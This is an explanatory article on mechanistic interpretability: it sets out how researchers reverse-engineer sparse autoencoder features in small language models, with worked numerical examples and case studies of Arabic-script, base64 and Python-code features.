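# Case studies in reverse-engineering sparse autoencoder features in language models

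## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what it takes to reverse-engineer one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a short list of active units, called features, from a much larger dictionary. Many features fire on something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or the quotation mark that opens a string in computer code. SAEs are a method in mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers use a trained network's weights and activity to try to recover the algorithms it runs.

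Reverse-engineering a feature means finding out which parts of the model activate it, by what computation, and how it then affects the output. It takes more than knowing that the feature fires on, say, the Golden Gate Bridge. "Feature" here always means a unit that the autoencoder has learned. Researchers disagree about whether the language model itself computes with that unit.

Part of the motivation is safety. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, describes an "ambitious dream" of listing all of a model's features and explaining its computations well enough to guarantee that the model will not, for example, deceive. The case studies are on a far smaller scale, examining one feature or a small group at a time.

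### The parts of a transformer

The language models studied here are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. It first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An unembedding matrix turns the final vector at each position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

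Most case studies use the description of this machinery that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. At each token position runs a residual stream, a vector that starts as the embedding. Every component reads from the stream and adds its result back. At any depth, then, the stream is a plain sum:

x = embedding + outputs of all earlier attention heads + outputs of all earlier MLPs

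An MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries and passes it through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A second matrix then turns the neurons' activity into a vector that the MLP adds to the stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. Leaving out biases, the output of one head at position i is

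Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the stream at an earlier (or the same) position j, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The shares add up to one. Two separable pieces of machinery are at work. The query and key matrices, together the QK circuit, set the shares, and so determine where the head looks. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, form the OV circuit and determine what it copies from there. In the phrase "it is", a head might attend from "is" back to "it" because of its QK circuit, and write a direction meaning roughly "preceded by *it*" because of its OV circuit. If a researcher runs the model once, records the shares and then holds them fixed, the head's output becomes a linear function of the streams it reads.

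LayerNorm complicates this slightly. Before most attention layers and MLPs, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scaling. Only the division is nonlinear, because the divisor depends on the whole vector. Researchers usually freeze the divisor, treating its value from one run as a constant. The remaining steps can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

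### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to study even though they are the obvious units to choose. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, earlier work by Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

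The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property a direction nearly at right angles to the others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in small networks trained to compress artificial properties into a narrow layer and then recover them. When a network had two dimensions for five properties and every property was usually present, it represented only the two most important. As the properties became rarer, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions.

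Suppose a model represents five properties as directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one property is present at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the two far ones. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removes all four false readings. But if two non-neighbouring properties are present together, each at strength 1, the direction between them reads 0.62 and passes the threshold, while the two properties present read 0.19 each and fail it. This interference is a serious problem only when properties often occur together, and most of what text can be about is absent from any given sentence.

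Neurons can become polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the lowest achievable prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss can fall to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that responds to two contexts. Partly for this reason, they gave up trying to build models without superposition and turned to methods that decompose an ordinary model's activity after training.

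### The autoencoder

The autoencoder takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x ≈ x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f has one entry per feature and is usually much longer than x. Row i of W_enc is the encoder vector of feature i, the direction the feature reads from. Together with a bias, it determines how strongly the feature fires for a given x. Column i of W_dec is the feature's decoder vector dᵢ, the direction it adds to the output when it fires. Many later autoencoders replace the ReLU with a variant that has a minimum threshold.

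Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the training loss in this form, averaged over many activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, weighted by λ, and so pushes most entries of f to zero. It includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder vector, because otherwise training could halve the penalty by halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ, without changing the reconstruction. On Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the AI company Anthropic, dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features each had fewer than 300 active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The error term is the part of the activations they missed.

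This loss does not include the model's predictions, so an autoencoder could in principle learn regularities of the text that are present in the model's activations but play no part in what the model does. However, as Bricken and colleagues point out, because features are not trained for their effect on the output, a sensible effect is independent evidence that a feature matters.

### When it fires, what computes it, what it does

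The usual way to find out when a feature fires is to run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages that activate it. The strongest examples can make a feature look more specific than it is. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that nearly all the top examples mention the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Sampling from the whole range of activation strengths helps avoid this mistake. But even a description that fits every example establishes only a correlation, and doesn't show which of the many things the passages share drives the feature.

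To find what computes the feature, a researcher traces backwards from its encoder vector, through the weights or gradients, to the attention heads, earlier features and tokens that feed it. The researcher can check the result by patching, which means replacing a component's output with its output on a different text and measuring how much the feature's activation changes.

A feature affects the model through its decoder vector. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix gives the feature's logit weights, which measure how much it directly raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. These weights can overstate the real effect. The feature may be too weak to matter, it may fire only where other features already make the tokens it promotes very unlikely, or the approximation of LayerNorm may be poor. In a deep model, later layers also process the feature's output.

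Interventions give stronger evidence of what a feature does. To ablate a single feature, a researcher subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the activations and runs the rest of the model as usual. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) did this in two open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, for features whose logit weights picked out a coherent set of tokens. The logit of the top token moved by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Removing comparable features without coherent logit weights, at the same positions, moved it by 0.02 to 0.13. Other features affected attention in the next layer, which logit weights cannot reveal. When Liu and Deng removed features whose weights suggested that they focus a particular head's attention, that attention changed at least 43 times as much, at the median, as when they removed matched controls.

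Steering does the opposite of ablation by adding activity. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes this as changing the activation h to h + λv, where v is a steering vector built from one or more features and λ is the steering strength (unrelated to the λ in the sparsity penalty above). The researcher then reads what the model writes.

These tools can give conflicting results for the same feature. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered Gemma 2 with an early-layer feature that fires on the word "primary". Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering produced "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a late-layer feature whose logit weights favour "hair", but which does not fire mainly on that word, produced coherent text about a girl's hair. In their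 random samples, features in the first half of the model tended to match the tokens that activate them, while features in the last third tended to match the tokens they promote. Few did both. Keeping only the features with the strongest measured effect on the output roughly doubled the number of on-topic tokens per steered continuation, from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Choosing features by their activating examples alone would have included many that steer badly.

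### Direct attribution, with numbers

Tracing a feature back to the components that produce it is easy when its score is a linear function of the residual stream. In an invented model, the stream has three dimensions and the first layer has two attention heads. A feature is computed from the stream just after those heads, at the word "is" in "it is". Its encoder vector is (1, 2, −1) and its bias is −0.5. Each component's contribution to the score is the dot product of its output with the encoder vector.

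| Component | What it adds to the stream | Contribution to the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "is" | (2, 0, 1) | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 |
| Head A | (0, 1.5, 0) | 0 + 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Head B | (−1, 0, 1) | −1 + 0 − 1 = −2 |
| Residual stream (sum) | (1, 1.5, 2) | 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 |

With the bias, the score is 1.5, so the feature fires at 1.5. The split is exact, and each head's contribution can be split further among the words it attends to. Suppose head A gives 0.75 of its attention to "it" and 0.25 to "is", and that what its OV circuit copies from those words has dot products of 3.6 and 1.2 with the encoder vector. Then "it" supplies 0.75 × 3.6 = 2.7 of the head's contribution and "is" supplies 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, so the feature fires mostly because head A attends to "it".

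In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer. Each encoder vector therefore splits into one slice per head, and the feature's score is the sum of the dot products between each slice and its head's output. They call breaking down the score by head direct feature attribution.

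Even here, the method doesn't explain why head A attends to "it", because it takes the attention shares as given. Explaining that requires analyzing the QK circuit. The method also splits the score before the ReLU, so a part's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Head A contributes 3 to the score, but removing it would lower the feature's activation by only 1.5, because the score would drop from 1.5 to −1.5 and the ReLU would set the activation to 0.

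### What an MLP does to the split

Many autoencoders take their input from an MLP's neurons or its output rather than from the stream that enters it, so the sum passes through the neurons' nonlinearity first. For example, a neuron with a bias of −3 that receives 2 from the embedding and 2 from a head outputs ReLU(2 + 2 − 3) = 1. Removing either input reduces the output to ReLU(2 − 3) = 0. Ablation therefore attributes the full output of 1 to each input, for a total of 2. The output can't be divided into separate shares because the neuron computes something like "both inputs are present".

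A single neuron would still be manageable, because its score before the ReLU is linear in the stream and splits just as the feature's did in the table. But a typical feature is spread over many neurons. In a 512-neuron layer, Bricken and colleagues examined a feature with coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest coefficients were negative. Twenty-seven ReLU neurons can be on or off in about 134 million combinations, and each combination gives a different linear formula for the feature in terms of the stream. The same problem limits the tool built by Kissane and colleagues, which traces features back from one attention layer to another but cannot continue through the MLPs.

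Two methods for getting around this obstacle recur in the case studies. MLP linearization uses the MLP's gradient at one input to approximate the MLP as a linear function near that input. A transcoder is a sparse network that approximates the whole MLP from input to output, so its features read directly from the residual stream.

### One prompt or every input

The table above explains one feature on one prompt. On other text, the attention heads would attend to different positions and write different vectors. An explanation that holds for all inputs has to come from the weights, which do not change. If a feature reads the residual stream linearly, a researcher can take the dot product of its encoder vector with every embedding in the vocabulary. This step, called de-embedding, shows which tokens would activate the feature most, including any that no one thought to test.

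A model's weights also include connections that never matter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) analyses a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. On the direct path from token to output, the model's strongest weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The weight is a by-product of passing too many connections through a narrow residual stream, and other paths outweigh it.

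Weights into features can mislead in the same way. The same model has a transcoder feature that fires on line breaks in repetitive computer code. Attention to earlier code tokens determines when it fires, together with strong negative weights that keep it quiet on other kinds of blank space. Its largest positive direct weights, however, come from positions in the text, which makes it look like a feature that tracks position. Position also reaches the feature through attention, with nearly the opposite effect, so the two inputs add up to a roughly constant value. To see this, Turner and colleagues had to measure which weights changed the model's predictions on real text. Such measurements take a lot of computation even in a tiny model. Interference of this kind was the original reason for studying larger models through attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features drove which others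 on a single prompt.

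## Features for Arabic script and base64 text in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues tried most of the tests described above on a handful of features in a very small transformer. It has one attention layer, one MLP of 512 ReLU neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text rich in code and scientific papers. They then trained autoencoders on about 8 billion vectors of neuron activity, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Most of the detailed work uses a 4,096-feature dictionary called A/1. The label A/1/3450 means feature 3,450 in A/1, and labels starting with B refer to a second transformer.

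In a one-layer model, only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding follow the MLP, so a feature's effect on the logits is linear apart from LayerNorm's rescaling. The feature's logit weights therefore describe nearly everything it does, whereas in deep models they are only a rough guide.

### Five claims about a feature

For each feature, the team tried to establish that:

1. It is specific. When it fires, the context it supposedly stands for is usually present.
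2. It is sensitive. When the context is present, the feature usually fires.
3. It has a suitable effect on the model's output.
4. It does not correspond to any single neuron.
5. A similar feature turns up when researchers train an autoencoder on a different model.

Testing the first two claims on millions of tokens requires a program that can recognise the context. The team therefore chose four contexts with easily defined characters: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and two symbols. They acknowledge that they picked these features for ease of analysis. A feature for text about fantasy games would be much harder to check this way.

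The program's score, or proxy, for a string s is

log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

where P(s) is the product of the overall frequencies of the string's tokens. For DNA, the proxy treats every letter as a random choice among A, T, C and G. A string of eight such letters then has a probability of (1/4)⁸, or about 1 in 65,000. If it consists of two tokens that each make up a millionth of all text, P(s) is 1 in a trillion, and the score is about 16.5. A positive score means the string is more likely in the context than in text generally. For Arabic and Hebrew, the proxy uses the ranges that Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, assigns to each script.

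### The Arabic feature

Feature A/1/3450 fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% at activations above 5. Counting activations overstates the importance of the weak ones on other text, because their effects on the output are proportionally weak. They may also mean that the autoencoder has learned a direction slightly off the ideal one.

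The sensitivity of A/1/3450 is less clear-cut. In a random sample of text, the feature missed five instances of the prefix "ال" ("al-", the Arabic definite article), and another Arabic feature, A/1/3134, fired on exactly those instances. The tokenizer causes further gaps because it splits some Arabic characters into two tokens, one per byte. For example, ث becomes the byte D8 followed by the byte AB. A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last token of such a character, while A/1/3399 fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between A/1/3450's activation and the script proxy was 0.74.

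Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found that larger models also have several features that work together for some languages, and that ablating them jointly has more effect than ablating them one at a time. Testing one Arabic feature alone can thus understate how much the model relies on Arabic features as a group.

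To test the third claim, Bricken and colleagues first looked at the feature's logit weights. Most tokens have weights near zero, but a small separate cluster of Arabic characters and pieces of them has high weights. The cluster includes the bytes D8 and D9, which begin many Arabic characters. The team then ablated the feature on real text. In one short passage where the feature was active on every token, ablation made the model worse at predicting all the Arabic tokens and better at predicting a full stop. In the examples they show, the only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

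They also pinned A/1/3450 at its highest observed value and gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which has an obvious continuation. The model instead generated text that matched their interpretation of the feature as one for Arabic script. In a one-layer model, this provides little evidence beyond the logit weights, since pinning a feature amounts to adding a large multiple of those weights at every step. Ablation is more informative because it shows that the feature makes a difference at its natural strength, alongside everything else the model computes.

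The fourth claim is that the autoencoder did not merely copy a neuron that was already interpretable. The team searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found only one example containing Arabic script. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic makes up only a small part of that mixture. This fits the superposition hypothesis because languages such as Arabic and Korean rarely appear in the same passage, so their features can share a neuron with little interference. Someone studying the model one neuron at a time would probably have missed how it handles Arabic.

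Most features seem to be spread out in this way. Neel Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication and Commentary*, trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model and measured how much of each decoder vector comes from its largest entries. Excluding features that almost never fire, about 92% were spread over many neurons, 4% were mostly a single neuron, and 4% were concentrated on roughly ten. He could not rule out that the "true" features are more concentrated and that the autoencoder adds noise.

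For the fifth claim, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point, and trained a separate autoencoder for it. The second model's best match for the Arabic feature, B/1/1334, also fires on Arabic script, and its activations have a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original feature. The other three features also have close counterparts in the second model.

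| Feature | Correlation with its proxy | Correlation with its counterpart in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script (A/1/3450) | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA (A/1/2937) | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script (A/1/416) | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 (A/1/2357) | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The lower numbers in the middle column partly reflect flaws in the proxies. The base64 proxy also accepts hexadecimal strings, for which the model has a separate feature. The DNA proxy rejects "TGG AGT" because of the space. The team read a sample of cases where the DNA feature and its proxy disagreed, and judged the feature correct in all but two. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the fact, and they make the sensitivity claim hard to refute because whatever a feature misses can be attributed to another feature or to an overly broad proxy. The evidence for specificity is much stronger. The team put more effort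 into it because a feature that fires only in one rare context cannot be polysemantic in the usual way.

Features chosen for convenience are weak evidence about the rest. To judge more typical ones, one author scored a sample of 162 features and neurons for interpretability, on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. He rated 412 ranges of activation strength, so that weak activations counted as well as strong ones. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis about what activated the neuron.

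### One base64 feature becomes three

Base64 encodes data as text by writing each group of six bits as one of 64 characters, so four characters encode three bytes. The text looks like random letters and digits, and it appears in web addresses, email attachments and source code.

The smallest dictionary, with 512 features, has one base64 feature. It fires on all tokens of base64 strings and raises the logits of typical fragments such as "zc" and "Ct". The dictionary with 4,096 features has three base64 features, and the team at first suspected a bug. A/1/2357 fires mostly on letters, and A/1/2364 fires on single digits. A/1/1544 fires on some strings and not others, with no obvious pattern.

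Tokenization explains the digit feature. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so it would split "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". If the current token is a lone "8", the next one can't be a digit, because the tokenizer would have joined the two. The model can therefore predict something about the next token even in a random string. The logit weights fit this account. According to Joshua Batson, a co-author who described the investigation online as thebasepoint (2023), the letter and digit features promote nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature suppresses the ten digits.

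The third feature took longer to understand. Another co-author, Brian Chen, noticed that it fired strongly on "ICAg", which is the base64 encoding of three spaces. A space is the byte 00100000, and base64 splits three of them into the six-bit groups 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000. These are the numbers 8, 2, 0 and 32, which base64 writes as I, C, A and g. Chen then decoded the feature's examples, and every one contained readable text, usually computer code.

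Base64 decodes correctly only from the start of a four-character group, and the examples are fragments, so Bricken and colleagues chose the substring of each example that yielded the most readable characters. This makes readable text slightly more likely to appear by chance, but twelve random bytes would all be printable characters only about once in 150,000 tries. They found no readable text when they applied the same procedure to the top examples of the other two features.

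As the dictionary grows from 512 to 4,096 to 16,384 features, the number devoted to base64 goes from one to three to many more, a pattern the team calls feature splitting. Other features split too. A small dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. A larger one has a feature for "the" in writing about machine learning, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. The finer features make different predictions, so splitting does more than divide up identical cases.

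Their explanation is that the model has clusters of related features that point in similar directions, and a small dictionary represents each cluster with a single entry. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a summary for general readers, compares dictionary size to a knob that sets the resolution. On this view, one base64 feature and three base64 features are both correct, at different levels of detail.

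Such specific features may be artifacts of the sparsity penalty, which rewards explaining a token with one active feature instead of two. The autoencoder may therefore use a single feature for "*the* in physics" even if the model represents "the" and "physics" separately. Bricken and colleagues take this possibility seriously but think the specific features are at least partly real, because a model that kept "the" and "physics" separate could only add the two sets of logits, whereas a combined feature allows sharper predictions. They did not settle the question. In either case, explaining what computes "the base64 feature" explains one entry in a dictionary of a particular size.

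Splitting also affects the encoder. The three base64 features have similar decoder vectors because they promote similar tokens. Their encoder vectors are further apart, which helps stop one feature from firing on another's tokens. Tracing one of these features back from its decoder vector would make it hard to distinguish from the other two.

### When two models agree on firing but not on logit weights

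The four features in the table match their nearest counterparts in the second transformer more closely than the typical feature does. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its nearest counterpart is 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

Logit weights agree much less well, with a correlation of only 0.23 for the Arabic pair. In the most extreme case, features A/1/3949 and B/1/3321 both fire on "pone", short for the journal *PLOS ONE*, in citation codes such as "@pone.0082392". Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, yet their logit weights are negatively correlated.

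Both features nevertheless predict the full stop after "pone", and the full stop is the only token with a high logit weight in both models. The correlation, however, counts every token in the vocabulary equally, and the thousands of others have small weights that look like interference from superposition. These small weights can differ between models without affecting predictions, because the rest of the model already makes those tokens very unlikely.

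To compare effects that matter, the team multiplied the feature's activation at each position by its logit weight for the token that actually came next:

attribution at position j = fᵢ(tⱼ) × vᵢ(tⱼ₊₁)

Here fᵢ(tⱼ) is the activation of feature i at token tⱼ, and vᵢ(tⱼ₊₁) is its logit weight for the following token. By this measure, features that fire together in the two models also tend to help with the same predictions. Some agreement is expected because the score includes the activation. But the pone case shows that a low correlation between logit weights is poor evidence that two features differ in function.

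In its summary, Anthropic calls the features "largely universal between different models", a broader claim than this comparison supports. The two transformers have the same architecture and training data, and Bricken and colleagues call this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. They find some wider support in *Softmax Linear Units*, where Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had found a base64 neuron in models with a different kind of MLP.

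Two features can also fire on the same text for different reasons. *Case Studies in Reverse Engineering Sparse Autoencoder* (2024), a follow-up on other small models, describes the risk of "illusory" universality, in which similar-looking features depend on different mechanisms and behave differently on unusual inputs. Correlations measured on ordinary text could easily fail to reveal this.

### A control with shuffled weights

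An autoencoder might find interpretable features because of regularities in the text rather than anything the model has learned. To check, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of the trained transformer and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys what the model has learned.

Many of the resulting features fire on one token, such as "span" or "nature". Others fire on seemingly arbitrary subsets of a broad context such as computer code, and the team could not make sense of them. Human raters scored the trained model's features higher.

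Automated scoring gave the opposite result. To score a feature, the language model Claude writes a short explanation of it from examples, then uses only that explanation to predict how strongly the feature fires on new text. The shuffled model's features had a higher median score because explanations of single-token features, such as "fires on *span*", are easy to state and apply. Among features that respond to more than one token, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as well as ordinary polysemantic neurons. A high score therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

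In a second automated test, Claude judged whether particular tokens would plausibly follow when a feature fires. It was right 74% of the time for the trained model's features and 58% for its neurons, where guessing would give 50%. Features from the shuffled model scored about 50%, but this was almost inevitable because the weights connecting them to the output were random too. The match between what a feature fires on and what it promotes is better evidence, because the autoencoder's training does not reward it. However, the match does not show how much of the firing pattern comes from the text alone. Later researchers studied that question using random networks and repeated autoencoder training.

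### Effects without causes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns a feature's effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues follow some effects beyond a single prediction. The base64 feature promotes tokens that, once generated, activate the same feature again. In names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one feature fires on the capitalised words and promotes an underscore, while another fires on the underscore and promotes more capitals. The team compares these loops to finite state automata, simple machines that step between a fixed set of states. The features in these loops affect each other through the generated text, not through connections inside the network.

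The case studies barely trace what computes a feature. Decoding the strings that activate A/1/1544 revealed what they have in common, but a one-layer transformer is unlikely to decode base64. The model may instead have learned common fragments such as "ICAg", though nobody has tested this.

The Arabic feature fires on the second token of ث, the byte AB. That byte also ends characters in other scripts, such as the Cyrillic Ы, so it does not identify the script on its own. If the feature distinguishes an Arabic AB from the others, an attention head must have moved information from an earlier position. Identifying the head and the information it moved requires working backwards through the 512 neurons.

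## Four features in a one-layer model, traced back to tokens and attention heads

MLP linearization, which treats the MLP as linear around one input, is a way to trace a feature back through the neurons. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda applied it to autoencoder features during a two-week research sprint in the winter of 2023–24. Their write-up, *Case Studies in Reverse Engineering Sparse Autoencoder* (2024), covers five features, four of them in a one-layer transformer called GELU-1L. They call the work very preliminary and report both failures and successes.

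### The model and the choice of features

GELU-1L resembles the transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied. Its residual stream has 512 dimensions, its attention layer has eight heads, numbered from 0, and its vocabulary has 48,262 tokens. It was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% from web text and 20% from Python code. It is named after its neurons' nonlinear function, GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. The case studies list 1,024 neurons in the MLP, but Nanda lists 2,048 for the same model in *Open Source Replication and Commentary*. The higher figure is probably right, since MLPs are usually four times as wide as the residual stream, but the analysis doesn't depend on it.

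Nanda had trained the autoencoder, which has 16,384 features and takes the neurons' activity as input. In the autoencoder he described for this model, about 60% of features fire on fewer than one token in 10,000, and he could not interpret them. A feature picked at random would therefore probably be useless, so Chlenski looked for better candidates by scoring pairs of features and tokens. A pair scored high only if the feature fired mostly on that token and fired on most of the token's occurrences.

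| Feature | Fires mainly on | Why the team picked it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | `('` in code | Among the first frequently firing features by index number |
| 4542 | "is" after "it" | Fires mostly on one token, but only in a few contexts |
| 10996 | `'t`, as in "doesn't" | Fires on one token, at almost every occurrence |
| 4958 | "is" in religious or political text | Largely at random |

The team calls this selection "relatively unprincipled". They finished every case they started, so these four were not picked from a longer list of attempts. But four features are far too few to show how often the method works.

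### Turning a feature into a direction in the stream

Before the autoencoder applies its bias and ReLU, a feature's score is the dot product of its encoder vector w with the neurons' activity. Let neuron k have input weights uₖ and bias bₖ, and let φ be the GELU function. Leaving LayerNorm aside for now, the score depends on the stream x as follows:

s(x) = w · MLP(x) = Σₖ wₖ φ(uₖ · x + bₖ)

Here MLP(x) means the activity of the neurons. If the MLP were linear, it would amount to multiplying x by some matrix M. The score would be w · Mx, which equals (Mᵀw) · x, and Mᵀw would be the direction in the stream that drives the feature. A real MLP has no such matrix, but near a chosen input x₀ the gradient plays the same role:

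n = ∇s(x₀) = Σₖ wₖ φ′(uₖ · x₀ + bₖ) uₖ

Each neuron contributes its input weights, multiplied by its coefficient in the encoder vector and by the slope of its response at x₀. A neuron that is firmly off has a slope near zero, so it contributes almost nothing. The contributions add up to a single vector n of 512 numbers, however many neurons the feature involves. A small change to the stream changes the score by roughly the dot product of n with that change.

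De-embedding n takes a single matrix multiplication. It ranks all 48,262 tokens by how strongly each would drive the feature along the direct path, which runs from the embedding to the MLP without passing through attention.

Attention heads take one more step. A head adds Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ to the stream at position i for each position j it attends to, so that position contributes

Aᵢⱼ n · (W_O W_V xⱼ) = Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V)ᵀn · xⱼ

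The vector (W_O W_V)ᵀn is n pulled back through the head's OV matrix. Its dot product with a token's embedding measures how much that token would raise the score if the head gave it full attention.

A model with two stream dimensions and two ReLU neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

neuron 1 = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2)

neuron 2 = ReLU(3x₂ − 2)

Suppose the feature's encoder coefficients are 2 for neuron 1 and −1 for neuron 2. The current token's embedding is (2, 0) and attention adds (0, 1), so x₀ = (2, 1). Neuron 1 then outputs 2, neuron 2 outputs 1, and the score is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Both neurons are on, so both slopes are 1, and

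n = 2 × (1, 2) − 1 × (0, 3) = (2, 1)

The embedding contributes (2, 1) · (2, 0) = 4 and attention contributes (2, 1) · (0, 1) = 1. The neurons' biases account for the remaining −2.

De-embedding assigns a score of 3 to a different token, whose embedding is (1, 1). If attention stays the same, replacing the current token with this one should therefore lower the feature's score by 1. The stream becomes (1, 2), the neurons output 3 and 4, and the score is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, as predicted. Suppose that attention's output came from one head, which copies the first entry of whatever it attends to into the second entry of the stream. Pulling n back through this head gives (1, 0). If the head attended fully to a token with embedding (1, 3), that token would contribute 1, the same amount that attention supplied.

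These predictions are exact only while both neurons stay on, so a direction found at one input can be badly wrong at another. For example, if x₂ falls below ⅔, neuron 2 switches off and the gradient becomes 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4). Attention's entry in the stream then counts four times as much as before.

### Where the method comes from

The approach extends *Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2023), which starts from a difference between output logits, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", and works back through the unembedding, the OV matrices and linearized MLPs to find the direction in the residual stream that pushes the model toward one pronoun. The case studies apply the same procedure to an autoencoder feature instead of a difference between logits.

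Researchers were already using gradients to save time. Patching needs a new run of the model for every component tested, so Nanda's *Attribution Patching* estimates its effect by multiplying the gradient by the difference between two runs' activations. For every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates a saving of about 30,000-fold. De-embedding saves work in the same way, since testing the whole vocabulary by patching would take 48,262 runs. Dunefsky and Cohan added the idea of treating the gradient as a direction worth studying in its own right.

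There is some evidence that an MLP is often close to linear for individual features, even though its purpose is to compute something nonlinear. *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* reports that in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, a linear function can model a large fraction of the features computed between the residual stream and the MLP.

### An opening quotation mark and a Hindi letter

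Feature 8 fires mostly on `('`, the parenthesis and quotation mark that open a list of strings in Python. In most of its strongest examples, the next token is "django" (a web framework), which also has the feature's highest logit weight. The activating examples and logit weights alone seem to explain the feature fully.

De-embedding put `('` first, as expected. But the tokens near the top also included ह, a letter of the script used for Hindi. The team suspected a bug, so they ran the model on a test prompt containing the letter. The feature did respond to ह, though less than to `('`. (The scores they recorded leave out the autoencoder's bias and ReLU, so they are better evidence that the letter drives the feature than of how strongly it would fire in normal use.)

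The activating examples did not show this. They came from 1.6 million tokens of web text and code, where Hindi letters are presumably rare, and a list of the strongest examples would omit a weaker response anyway.

It remains unclear why the feature responds to ह. The team found that several other tokens have embeddings closer to that of `('` than ह's is, yet do not trigger the feature. This counts against the explanation that the feature picks up ह because the model stores it in nearly the same direction as `('`. The team could not decide whether the feature has two real meanings or whether the response to ह is interference.

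The rest of the feature's input comes from attention, mainly heads 0 and 3. In one example, head 0 contributes through the token `':` and through `('` itself, while head 3 contributes through a run of closing brackets. More generally, de-embedding through the OV matrices shows that head 0's top tokens are mostly ones that open strings or lists, along with line breaks followed by spaces. Head 3's include many closing brackets such as `})`. Together, the heads seem to detect that the surrounding text is code, particularly code with lists of strings.

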